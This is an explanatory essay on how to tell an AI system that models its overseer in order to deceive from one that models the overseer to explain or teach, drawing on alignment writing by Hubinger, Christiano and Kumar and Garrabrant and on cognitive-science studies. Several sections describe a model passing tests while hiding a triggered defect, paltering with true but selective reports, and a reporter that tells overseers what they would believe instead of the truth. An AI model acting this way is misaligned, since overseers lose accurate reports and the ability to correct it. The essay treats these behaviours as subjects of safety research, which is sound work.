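# Telling deceptive modeling of an overseer from cooperative theory of mind

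## Why predicting an overseer's beliefs is not yet deception

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or knows, and to use that to predict what the agent will think or do. A teacher uses it to guess which step of a proof will confuse the class, and a poker player uses it to guess how an opponent will interpret a raise. An AI system can apply the same ability to its overseer, the person or system that inspects it, judges its outputs and decides whether to approve or correct it. If it can estimate what the overseer will believe after reading each of several reports, it can use those estimates to pick either the clearest report or the most misleading one.

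Cooperative theory of mind means predicting another agent's beliefs in order to help that agent understand or decide well. Deception has many definitions. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically give someone else a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that lies to a hired worker so that he will solve a captcha for it fits this definition. A compulsive liar whose lies serve no consistent end does not, and neither does a language model that flatters its users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery. The definition doesn't mention predicting beliefs. Both deceiving and explaining reliably require it, which makes them hard to tell apart.

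The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assumptions about them can be used to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials.

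A later version of the experiment is more relevant to overseers. Premack and Woodruff filmed the same four problems with two different actors: Keith, who was Sarah's favorite trainer, and a man they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. Each pair of photographs now showed a good outcome and a bad one, such as the actor lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. Sarah picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, but only two times out of eight for Bill. In a further test with Bill alone, which added bad outcomes unrelated to the problem on screen, she picked a bad outcome ten times out of twelve, and nine of those ten were related to the problem. If she understood Bill's predicament, she seems to have understood it about as well as Keith's and still chosen differently.

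Premack and Woodruff could not rule out that Sarah thought Bill less competent and was predicting his failure, rather than picking what she would like to see. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) note that other researchers published data in the same year as the original study suggesting that simple association could solve its tasks. Thirty years later, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Call and Tomasello, 2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none at that date that they understand false beliefs. Sarah's choices therefore illustrate, more than they prove, that knowing what another agent is trying to do does not determine what one will do about it.

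### A property that an overseer could verify

For AI systems, the question arose from the practical problem of making sure that a trained model doesn't behave terribly on any input. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, took up a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the training process penalizes the model for each one. But the adversary can't find some inputs. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, which nobody had factored at the time. A deceptive model could behave well unless its input contained the two factors. Testers couldn't produce such an input without factoring the number, so the model would pass every test and then misbehave once somebody published the factors. A model trained on a lot of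 web text could use a cruder trigger, such as the date.

Testing has limits even when no trigger is involved. Hubinger considers a simple case where a model has some fixed but unknown probability of behaving acceptably at each step, all steps are independent, and the tester initially treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After m clean steps in training, the chance of at least one failure during n steps of deployment is n/(m + n + 1). A million clean training steps followed by a thousand steps of deployment leave a risk of about 0.1%. If deployment also runs to a million steps, the risk is about one half. The starting assumption is pessimistic, as Hubinger notes, and better prior information would lower these figures. But the calculation also assumes that training and deployment look alike to the model, and a model searching for differences between them would break that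 assumption.

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (posted as evhub, 2019), Hubinger explains why an overseer might want to look inside a model. Verifying a behavioral property requires testing every input, whereas an overseer can verify a mechanistic property, one that concerns how the model computes its answers, by inspecting the model. He therefore proposes finding an acceptability criterion, a property that an overseer checks for inside a model because models that have it should be safe. His candidates include corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction), myopia (attending only to the question at hand and ignoring longer-term consequences) and non-deception.

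Such a criterion must satisfy two conditions, both of which go back to Christiano. First, every model that always meets the criterion must be safe, so that if the model also performs well on average, the overseer has nothing further to fear. Second, the criterion must not exclude too many useful models. The best model that meets it must perform nearly as well as the best safe model of any kind, so that requiring the criterion does not make a hard task much harder.

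Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. Hubinger counts a model as acceptable even if it makes honest mistakes or never does anything interesting, so a criterion that only inert models could meet would be safe but useless. A criterion that every model meets would not reduce performance, but it would not rule out any dangerous models either. Hubinger also requires that an overseer can verify the property without great difficulty and that training can find models that have it.

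Non-deception is a goal that doesn't by itself specify which computations an overseer with good inspection tools should look for. Checking whether a model predicts the overseer's beliefs isn't enough to detect deception, because a model will do this both when it is preparing to mislead the overseer and when it is working out how to explain itself.

### Belief predictor and selection rule

We can split the computation into two parts. The belief predictor estimates what a listener will believe after a given message. The selection rule is the criterion the system uses to choose among messages, given those estimates.

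The split between a belief predictor and a selection rule follows a division in Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training post. He conjectures that the most competitive models will carry out a coherent process of optimization. An overseer could then hope to separate such a model into a world model (its picture of how things are and what leads to what), a procedure for searching over options, and an objective. For a model that searches over possible strategies, he wants transparency tools to answer the question "what criterion is it using to select among them?" The overseer would check the objective directly, and would need to establish only that the other two parts don't favor one set of values over another. A belief predictor belongs with the world model, because a listener's beliefs are part of the world, while the selection rule belongs with the objective. Whether real models divide this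 way is an empirical question, and a network could easily blur the parts together. The split is still a useful way to state the problem, even for a model whose parts are hard to find.

Suppose a model has written a software patch and must report on it to a reviewer, who starts out at 50% that the patch is sound. The model can report everything it knows, send a report that contains only true statements but mentions only the favorable facts, or say nothing. Its belief predictor gives the following estimates of the probability the reviewer will then assign to the patch being sound.

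| Message | If the patch is faulty | If the patch is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 10% | 95% |
| True but selective report | 85% | 85% |
| Silence | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the patch is faulty and the model has detected this. A system that selects for accuracy sends whichever message brings the reviewer's belief closest to the truth. Here that is the full report, which leaves the reviewer 10% confident in the patch, when a perfectly informed reviewer would be at zero. A system that selects for approval instead sends the selective report, because it raises the reviewer's confidence the most, to 85%. Every sentence in the selective report is true, but the reviewer's belief ends up further from the truth than if the system had sent nothing. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering.

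Both systems made identical predictions, including the 85% estimate. The accuracy-seeking system used that estimate to recognize the selective report as one to avoid. Without the predictor, it might send the selective report by accident, for instance because the favorable facts were shorter to write up. An overseer who found only the three estimates inside either system would learn that it understands reviewers. Any evidence of deception would be in how the system then uses those estimates.

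Now suppose the patch is sound. The full report brings the reviewer's confidence to 95%, which is both the highest and the closest to the truth that any available message would produce, so both systems send it. The same would happen with other numbers, because making the reviewer more confident in a sound patch also brings the reviewer closer to the truth. The two rules rank any set of messages in the same order when the patch is sound and in exactly opposite orders when it is faulty. Even a thousand complete and candid reports on sound patches would therefore give a reviewer no evidence about which rule produced them.

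Planting faults and checking what the model reports separates the two rules if the model finds the faults and does not recognize the test. But the model's belief predictor could spoil the test. One of Hubinger's hard cases is a model that contains its own version of the overseer's standard of acceptable behavior. Such a model might consult the standard in order to meet it, or use it to decide when to misbehave, doing so only where it predicts that the overseer will not object. In the case of the patches, the second kind of model would send full reports whenever it expects the reviewer to notice an omission and selective ones otherwise. The better its predictor, the less we can infer about its selection rule from its behavior under test.

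The example also shows why simple criteria have trouble meeting both conditions. Requiring that the model never write a false sentence fails to exclude dangerous models, since the selective report contains only true sentences. Requiring that the model contain no estimate of what the reviewer will believe excludes the approval-seeking system as described, but it also excludes the accuracy-seeking one, which may be the system a reviewer most needs when the patch is long and the fault is subtle. How much usefulness would be lost under such a ban is debatable. A criterion that kept the accuracy-seeking system and rejected the approval-seeking one would have to depend on something besides whether the sentences are true and whether the model predicts the reviewer's beliefs.

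### Where the line might run

The literature contains several proposals for what, beyond predicting an overseer's beliefs, makes a system deceptive. The strictest position instead accepts the drawbacks of banning such prediction and trusts only systems that do not model people at all. A more familiar proposal counts a system as deceptive if it intends the overseer to believe something untrue, or if it systematically produces such beliefs to some end. Another lets a system represent the overseer's beliefs but forbids it to choose actions for their effect on those beliefs, a kind of restriction that Hubinger compares to a stop gradient. A further proposal considers how the belief changes, and accepts influence that works through evidence and reasons the overseer can weigh but not influence that gets around the overseer's judgment.

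## What tutoring, tact and persuasion by evidence require

Predicting what someone will believe and acting to change that belief are separate abilities. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, point out that research on theory of mind has focused on prediction, even though people also use it to teach, comfort and impress each other. Planning theory of mind means choosing actions for their predicted effect on someone else's mental state.

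Their example involves two friends, Harold and Grace, and a Lebanese food truck. Harold saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. Grace can predict that he will walk north at lunchtime without knowing anything about his mind, as long as she has noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck.

Getting Harold to the south lot is harder. Suppose he normally uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His leaving by that door would then be a strong sign that he was heading for the south lot. But if Grace urged him to use the south door today, he would step outside and turn north, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot. She would do better to tell him to look out of the south window, where he can see the truck. To work this out, she needs a causal model of Harold that represents what would happen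 if she intervened, not just which events tend to occur together.

Planning also takes more computation than prediction. Someone who only wants to know where Harold will go can work forward from the known facts. Grace has to come up with possible actions, predict the result of each and compare them, so she needs a set of options and a selection rule as well as a belief predictor.

People often influence each other without any of this. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may start using it more without thinking about why he smiles. Ho and colleagues call this a habit, and think habits explain much of everyday social behavior, including at least part of almost everything people say. They expect people to plan mainly when the goal or situation is new, such as when someone has to give critical feedback or avoid a high-stakes misunderstanding. Reporting an unfamiliar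 fault to an overseer is that kind of situation. A speaker who is rewarded for reassuring phrases may also keep using them out of habit when they are false, and so mislead people without predicting anyone's beliefs.

### Tutoring

Teaching is the clearest case where a helpful speaker plans around someone else's beliefs. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who knows which hypothesis h is correct and has to pick an example d to show a learner. The teacher chooses according to

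P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The right-hand side contains the learner's degree of belief in the correct hypothesis after seeing the example. The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favors examples that raise this belief. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis. As α grows, the teacher more often picks the example that raises the belief most.

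In their worked example, the teacher wants to convey one of six equally likely line segments and can show any of three pairs of labeled points. Two of the pairs each fit one other segment as well, so either would leave the learner 50% confident in the right answer. The third pair fits only the right segment and would make the learner certain. With α = 1, the teacher shows this best pair with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 50%, and each of the others 25% of the time. With α = 2, the teacher shows the best pair 67% of the time.

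Always showing the best pair is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner thinks. Shafto and colleagues argue that a softer preference works better when the teacher is wrong about this. Teachers can also be wrong about what the learner sees. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) note that studies of teaching often assume that teacher and learner perceive the same things, which isn't always true. They found that demonstrations hold up better than explanations when perceptions differ.

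The learner can also reason about the teacher. A teacher might want to convey a rectangle on a board by marking two points inside it. Many rectangles contain both points, but a learner who expects help can assume that the teacher chose opposite corners and infer the smallest rectangle that fits. A teacher who expects this inference will choose opposite corners. Shafto and colleagues solve for the point where the teacher's choices and the learner's inferences stop changing in response to each other. They don't claim that people consciously run through these steps.

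To test the model, 18 students played the teacher in this rectangle game. Of the points they placed inside the rectangle, 87% were in its corners, after correcting for area. Of the points they marked outside it, 97% were close to its edge, where they rule out the most alternatives. No learner was present, so the students had to imagine the effect of their examples. A learner who receives random points needs six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle, but one who knows that a teacher is helping can make a strong guess from two.

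### Informative speech

Choosing a word can involve a similar calculation. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, developed what researchers now call the rational speech act model. A speaker wants to refer to an object r in a context C, and the utility of a word w is

U(w; r, C) = ln P_literal(r | w, C) − D(w)

P_literal is the probability that a listener who takes the word literally would pick the right object. D(w) is the penalty for saying the word, which might depend on its length. The speaker chooses words with probability proportional to e^(αU), where α again measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

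Suppose that the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and that the speaker means the blue circle. "Circle" fits only that object, while "blue" fits two, so a literal listener would pick correctly with probability 1 after hearing "circle" and 1/2 after hearing "blue". If both words are equally easy to say and α = 1, the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A listener who understands this can learn more from a word than its literal meaning. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. On hearing "blue", a listener with no other information should therefore put 60% on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle".

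Frank and Goodman tested the model with 745 online participants. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and their average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Others heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions for these listeners combined the speaker's likely choices with a separate measurement of how noticeable each object was, and correlated with the bets at 0.99. The listener correlation was still 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed the predictions of 0 and 100. These are close fits, but on a very simple task in which the speaker only has to count how many objects a word applies to, and doesn't have to consider the listener's wishes, mistakes or suspicions.

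### Tact

Tactful speakers have to consider more. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, imagine that Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. Their model gives each possible reply w a utility of

U(w) = ω_inf ln P(s | w) + ω_soc E[V(s) | w] + ω_pres ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The informing term, ln P(s | w), is higher when the reply makes Bob more confident in the true rating s. The kindness term, E[V(s) | w], is the average value to Bob of the rating he infers, so a reply that makes him think he wrote a great poem scores well. The image term, ln P(φ | w), concerns what Bob concludes about Ann, where φ is the mix of honesty and kindness she wants him to see in her. The three ω weights set how much each goal matters, and C(w) is a penalty for longer replies.

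If Bob's poem is terrible, "It was terrible" informs him but hurts him, while "It was amazing" flatters him but misinforms him. "It wasn't terrible" is less informative than the blunt truth and less flattering than the lie, but it helps Ann's image by suggesting that she cares about both honesty and kindness.

Yoon and colleagues gave each of 202 people twelve such scenarios. They told participants that Ann wanted to be informative, kind or both, without mentioning her image, and asked which of eight replies she would most likely give. As the researchers had predicted beforehand, participants chose replies with "wasn't" more often when the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind. The full model explained 97% of the variance in people's choices.

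That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants almost never chose some of the replies, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A model without the kindness term explained 96%, and one without the image term explained 92%. Yoon and colleagues also compared the models with Bayes factors, which penalize needless flexibility. The data favored the full model over the next best, the one without kindness, by a factor of at least 50,000, and over the one without image by even more. When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.54 for image, 0.36 for informing and 0.11 for kindness. These weights come from fitting a model to participants' guesses about a fictional speaker, so they don't directly measure anyone's motives.

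In this model, concern for one's own image accounts for much of a speaker's tact. The image Ann projects also needn't match her actual priorities. In the fitted model for the "both" condition, she gives informing about three times as much weight as kindness but tries to look as though kindness matters more. This comparison is rough because the two weightings belong to different levels of the model. Yoon and colleagues also note that a speaker who wants to appear informative should be more negative than one who simply wants to inform, so an overseer shouldn't take harsh self-criticism as proof of candor.

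Polite speech doesn't have to come from a calculation like this, though. Most accounts emphasize either a speaker's goals or a community's conventions, so *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* combines the two. Zhao found in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* that language models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduce key effects from earlier research on politeness. They could do this by imitating the conventions of polite text, so showing that they plan around a listener's beliefs would take different tests.

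### Persuasion by evidence

A persuader starts with a conclusion and looks for the evidence that will best support it. To do this honestly and well, the persuader has to predict which true considerations the listener lacks and will find convincing. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a software patch is sound, and it is. The developer could mention that the patch passes the standard tests, which the reviewer already knows, or cite a formal property that the reviewer can't interpret, but neither would change the reviewer's confidence. The developer also has a stress-test log that the reviewer hasn't seen and would consider four times as likely if the patch were sound as if it were faulty. Showing the log raises the reviewer's confidence to 80%. All three facts are true and relevant, and the developer can only pick the useful one by modeling the reviewer.

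Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, add persuasion to the rational speech act model. Their speaker chooses a message u according to

U(u) = ln P(s | u) + β ln P(s\* | u)

Here s is the true state of the world and s\* is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe is true. The number β sets how much persuasion matters, and at β = 0 the speaker only tries to inform. Economists call the study of related choices Bayesian persuasion.

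In the Stick Contest experiment, a judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks is more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may reveal one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", and the other wins if the judge decides "shorter". They can only reveal real sticks, so in this model every message is equally informative and only the persuasive term affects which stick a contestant chooses.

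Suppose five sticks measure 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, for an average of 6. The contestant arguing for "longer" does best by revealing the 9-inch stick, which supports the correct verdict, and the one arguing for "shorter" by revealing the 2-inch stick, which supports the wrong one. Both show the judge something true and use the same selection rule, but with different targets.

A persuader also has to predict how the listener will interpret the persuader's motives, because the same true fact can help or hurt a case depending on what the listener expects. Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 participants which stick they thought a contestant would show, and then had them act as the judge. Two thirds expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When these participants saw only a weakly favorable stick, such as a 6-inch one from the contestant arguing for "longer", their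 average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. They seem to have reasoned that a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it. Among participants who didn't expect the strongest evidence, the average was 50.1.

### What a deceiver needs

Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, model deception with the same formula as teaching, but with α = −1 instead of 1. The misleader therefore favors examples that lower the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis.

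They tested this in a game with three windows in a row. A boat behind them fills one, two or all three windows. An informant sees the whole picture and hides one window, and the learner guesses whether there is boat or water behind it. The informant can't lie, because the other two windows show what is there. If the boat fills all three windows, showing both ends proves it. Showing one end and the middle leaves the learner at 50%, since a two-window boat would look the same. If the learner doesn't reason about the informant, a teacher with α = 1 shows both ends of this boat 50% of the time. For a misleader with α = −1, the weights for hiding the left, middle and right windows are 2, 1 and 2, so the misleader shows both ends only 20% of the time.

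People behaved like this, but more decisively. Teachers showed both ends of the largest boat 98% of the time, and misleaders hid one end 99% of the time. Across all boats, the model's predictions correlated with informants' choices at 0.93 for teaching and 0.98 for misleading. Learners guessed correctly 87% of the time with a teacher and 51% with a misleader, even though they knew which one they had.

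At first, informants could neither help nor mislead on two-window boats, because any choice left the learner with two possibilities. Teachers and misleaders therefore initially looked alike, just as an accurate reporter and an approval-seeking one look alike when a patch is sound. But over 48 rounds the teachers settled into patterns that learners could pick up. The number of teachers who made the same choice each time they faced the same problem rose from 3 of 15 to 12 of 15, while only 1 of 14 misleaders became consistent in this way.

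In a second experiment, Warner and colleagues didn't tell learners whether their partner was helping. Learners still rated teachers as helpful and misleaders as deceptive, with averages of 3.9 and −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10. This is mildly encouraging for overseers, though the researchers had to exclude 15 of the 46 pairs, mostly because learners misunderstood the instructions. The misleaders also had little reason to hide what they were doing. A deceiver who needed to keep an overseer's trust would have to consider how each message affected that trust, the same calculation that the image term describes in polite speech.

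The table compares what each activity requires.

| Activity | What the speaker predicts | What the speaker selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | How each example changes the learner's belief | Belief in the correct hypothesis |
| Informative speech | What a literal listener will take a word to mean | The right interpretation at low cost |
| Tact | What the listener will infer about the facts and about the speaker | A balance of accuracy, kindness and image |
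| Persuasion by evidence | What the listener lacks, finds convincing and suspects | Belief in a chosen conclusion |
| Deception with true evidence | The same as in persuasion | Disbelief in the truth, or belief in something false |

A deceiver, like a tutor or persuader, needs a belief predictor, a set of options and a way to compare them. Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people use shared machinery for cooperation and deception. Ho and colleagues report that regions associated with theory of mind are active both when people choose words in a cooperative game and when they make up deceptive clues in a competitive one. Deception also engages regions involved in effortful choice, but Ho and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty of planning.

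Deceivers don't always need to know the truth. Warner's misleader does, because the formula lowers belief in whichever hypothesis is correct. A persuader with a fixed target only needs to know which messages are available and what effect each would have. A system whose target is always its overseer's approval could therefore mislead without checking whether approval is deserved, whereas a tutor has to know the right answer before choosing an example.

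Some of these abilities might be easier to give up than others. An informative speaker in Frank and Goodman's game needs only a crude model of a literal listener, and would do just as well without being able to predict suspicion or trust. Without that ability, an assistant would be much less tactful. It would also be a somewhat worse tutor, because two points in opposite corners identify a rectangle only if the learner believes the tutor is trying to help.

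## The case for systems that do not model people

An overseer who can't tell how a system will use its predictions about people could insist on a system that makes none. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into building such systems. Their term "human model" covers learned models of what people want or approve of and models of other aspects of human thought and behavior, so it includes a belief predictor. They don't consider their arguments decisive, and they give several reasons why avoiding human models would be hard.

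### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers first run it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data to see whether it still copes. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should trust these designs more if the system produced them without modeling people. Such a system has no special help in making its designs appeal to human judges, so their approval is better evidence that a design is good.

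Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that, when the system knows nothing about its auditors, they approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system can instead predict the auditors well enough to make any design look convincing, they approve everything, and an approved design is good with probability 50%, the same as before the audit.

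Predicting the auditors does no harm by itself in this example. A system that only discarded the designs it expected them to reject would do part of their work, and 90% of what it submitted would be good. The audit fails when the system shapes its designs to fit the auditors' judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good ones. A system that had correctly learned that people don't want to be fooled would respect that preference, but developers who counted on this would be relying on the system's selection rule, which they need the audit to check.

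Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for a test. A test score is a fairly good measure of what a student knows if the student studied the material. If the student studied past tests instead, the score measures skill at passing tests, and the higher it rises, the less likely it is to reflect knowledge. A human model is like those past tests because it contains information about how the auditors will judge.

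Leaving out human models doesn't make an audit fully independent. When developers reject a flawed design, they usually change the system and try again, which favors systems whose flaws they fail to notice. If a system could produce only bad designs, and auditors had a 10% chance of approving each one, there would be about a 65% chance that they approved at least one in ten independent attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors, because such a system can select for their approval throughout its search for a design.

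### Closeness to manipulation

A second argument is that developers may build something slightly different from what they designed, so they should want nearby designs to be safe too. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system with a good psychological model of people can more easily find the mistakes they will make and the loopholes they will overlook.

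Warner and colleagues used the same formula for teaching and misleading, and a single sign error in it would turn a teacher into a misleader. The same error would probably be less dangerous in a system that solves abstract puzzles, because that system's objective has little to do with people. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that outsiders could use threats against a system that cares about human values, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

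Garrabrant later emphasized a different kind of closeness, the difficulty an overseer looking inside a system would have in telling modeling from manipulation. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of their distinguishing a system that models its overseer to manipulate them from one that does so for a legitimate purpose. If he is right, the absence of human models should be the acceptability criterion, because a ban on all thinking about people is the only rule the overseer could enforce.

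Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that modeling people makes a system harder to oversee, but he was more optimistic that overseers could manage. He also pointed out that keeping systems from modeling people makes one kind of oversight harder. To influence how a system reasons, as well as what it concludes, people need to give it feedback on its reasoning, and this feedback contains information about them. Developers who withhold it would reveal less about themselves, but their system might reach correct answers by a process nobody understands.

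Garrabrant accepted that both approaches carry risks and wasn't sure which risk was greater. He wanted more work on systems without human models because few people were studying them. Shah thought improving oversight was much more likely to succeed. In his view, how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, so a system working on physics would need to model people much less than one working on marketing, however developers trained it. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might seek more resources and so have a reason to learn about the world, including people.

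### The human simulator

A system can mislead its overseer without choosing any message for its effect on the overseer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes how this could happen.

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI system that controls the machinery considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

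The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that can use this internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can only train it on cases where people are confident of the right answer, and they hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

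- The direct translator converts what the system represents about the world into human terms. If the system keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases, people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there, because a person watching the video would believe so.

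Labeling mistakes would favor the human simulator. If people labeled 10,000 training questions and got 1% of them wrong, training would penalize a perfect translator for 100 correct answers. A perfect simulator would reproduce the mistakes and receive no penalty.

The human simulator uses a belief predictor to estimate what the overseer would believe, then reports that estimate as if it were the truth, without comparing messages by their effects. Suppose a reviewer has seen only the favorable facts about a faulty software patch and is 85% confident in it. A human simulator would tell the reviewer that the patch is probably sound, even if another part of the same model had detected the fault. An overseer who looked inside the model for a plan to deceive wouldn't find one. This is a good reason to worry about belief prediction itself, as well as what a system is trying to achieve with it.

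The simulator could also affect a system that does plan. If the SmartVault's developers used the reporter's answers to choose among action sequences, those that fooled people would score well. Training would then reward the SmartVault for tampering with its sensors.

An overseer might be able to catch the simulator by looking for its model of people. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the reporter problem and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* explains that some of them would train a reporter to be useless for predicting what a person will believe. One way is to give a second model the reporter's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, and penalize the reporter during training whenever the second model can use them to predict human behavior.

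The Alignment Research Center answered these proposals with an obfuscated human simulator, which simulates a person in a scrambled form that the second model can't use. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than the translator, and training might find it first. This worst-case argument shows that the penalty can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator.

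### Hiding information about people

Six months before the SmartVault report, Christiano considered preventing simulation by withholding the information it requires. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021), he uses "instrumental policy" to mean predicting what a person would say, or otherwise gaming the training objective, instead of answering honestly. An AI system that knew little about people or about how its developers trained it would have trouble making those predictions, so honest answers might be easier for it to learn.

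He concludes that this probably isn't a good solution. A system with no information about people couldn't reuse an existing human model to answer questions. But some information would almost certainly get through, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training the system to answer people's questions also gives it enough information to infer how they picture the world. It could then learn to predict what they would believe after seeing a given set of observations, even if it had started with no human model.

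Christiano also worries about relying on a fixed set of secrets while AI systems keep getting better at working things out. He would rather find methods that work even when a system understands people and its own training well. He leaves open the option of hiding information in case other approaches fail, because it would remove some of the obstacles to honest answers that he had identified.

A simpler version of the problem, called *epistemic exclusion*, appears on Arbital, a website of reference articles about AI alignment. The problem is how to build an AI system that is very good at predicting the rest of the world but never learns what is in your basement. Because most facts are connected to many others, a system that had to predict everything outside the basement would probably develop something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

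The transit system also has this problem. To predict train crowding, it needs information about when people travel and how long they will wait. Developers could remove every explicit description of passengers and still get a model that represents crowds somewhat like a fluid but gives them preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that such a task is hard even to specify without modeling people. They add that abstract puzzles also contain some information about whoever designed them.

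It would also be difficult to check whether a system was ignorant of people. Developers could train a second model to extract facts about people from the system's internal states. But as a comment on *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* points out, the second model might learn those facts for itself, so its success wouldn't show that the system contained them. If the developers prevented this by giving the second model little time or computing power, the system might be able to store the facts in a form the second model couldn't read.

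### What a ban would cost

People often leave things out when they describe what they want, and a system that understands them can fill in some of the gaps. Without human models, people would have to specify each useful task precisely enough that the system could do it without such understanding. They could write these specifications alone or with help from other systems that don't model people, but Kumar and Garrabrant admit that nobody has an obvious way to do this in complex domains. Even if a system were excellent at proving theorems or designing tiny machines, people would still have to work out how to use the results to make the future better.

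A ban would also rule out some proposals for making AI systems safe. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano defines corrigibility broadly, as a disposition to help people stay informed, correct their mistakes and remain in control. The system he describes turns off when its overseer presses the off button because it predicts the overseer wants it to. He thinks even a fairly inaccurate model of a person would be enough to predict this, or that the person doesn't want the system to lie. He also expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable.

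This proposal depends on exactly what the system predicts. Christiano imagines it predicting how happy the overseer would be if the system took an action. If the system is considering the action because it would manipulate the overseer, he thinks it could easily predict an objection. But if it predicts only how the overseer will feel afterwards, successful manipulation might score well, because the overseer won't have noticed it. To be safe, the system has to predict what the overseer would say about an accurate description of the action, including its purpose. Christiano acknowledges that such a predictor might also be unreliable in situations unlike its training.

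A total ban would also remove much of the tutoring and explanation that overseers could use, so it might not meet the condition that a criterion must spare useful models. The loss would be smaller in some technical fields. A program can check a formal proof without an explanation, so a theorem prover doesn't need a model of what confuses its users.

A partial restriction might preserve more. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands objects and technology but can model human minds only in some limited way. The crude model of a literal listener in Frank and Goodman's game might be limited enough for such a system. A closely related problem, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as unsolved, is how a system can explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever would make them score its explanation highest.

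The direct translator in the SmartVault example would need something like this limited model. It has to know that people consider a diamond safe when it is inside the vault, but it doesn't have to predict what they would infer from a misleading video. So developers would want it to learn human concepts without learning how people reason from evidence. Christiano's argument about hiding information suggests this would be difficult, because the answers that teach a system what people mean also show how they think.

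### Why language models are a hard case

Developers can build some capable systems that contain very little information about people. A program can learn to play Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made.

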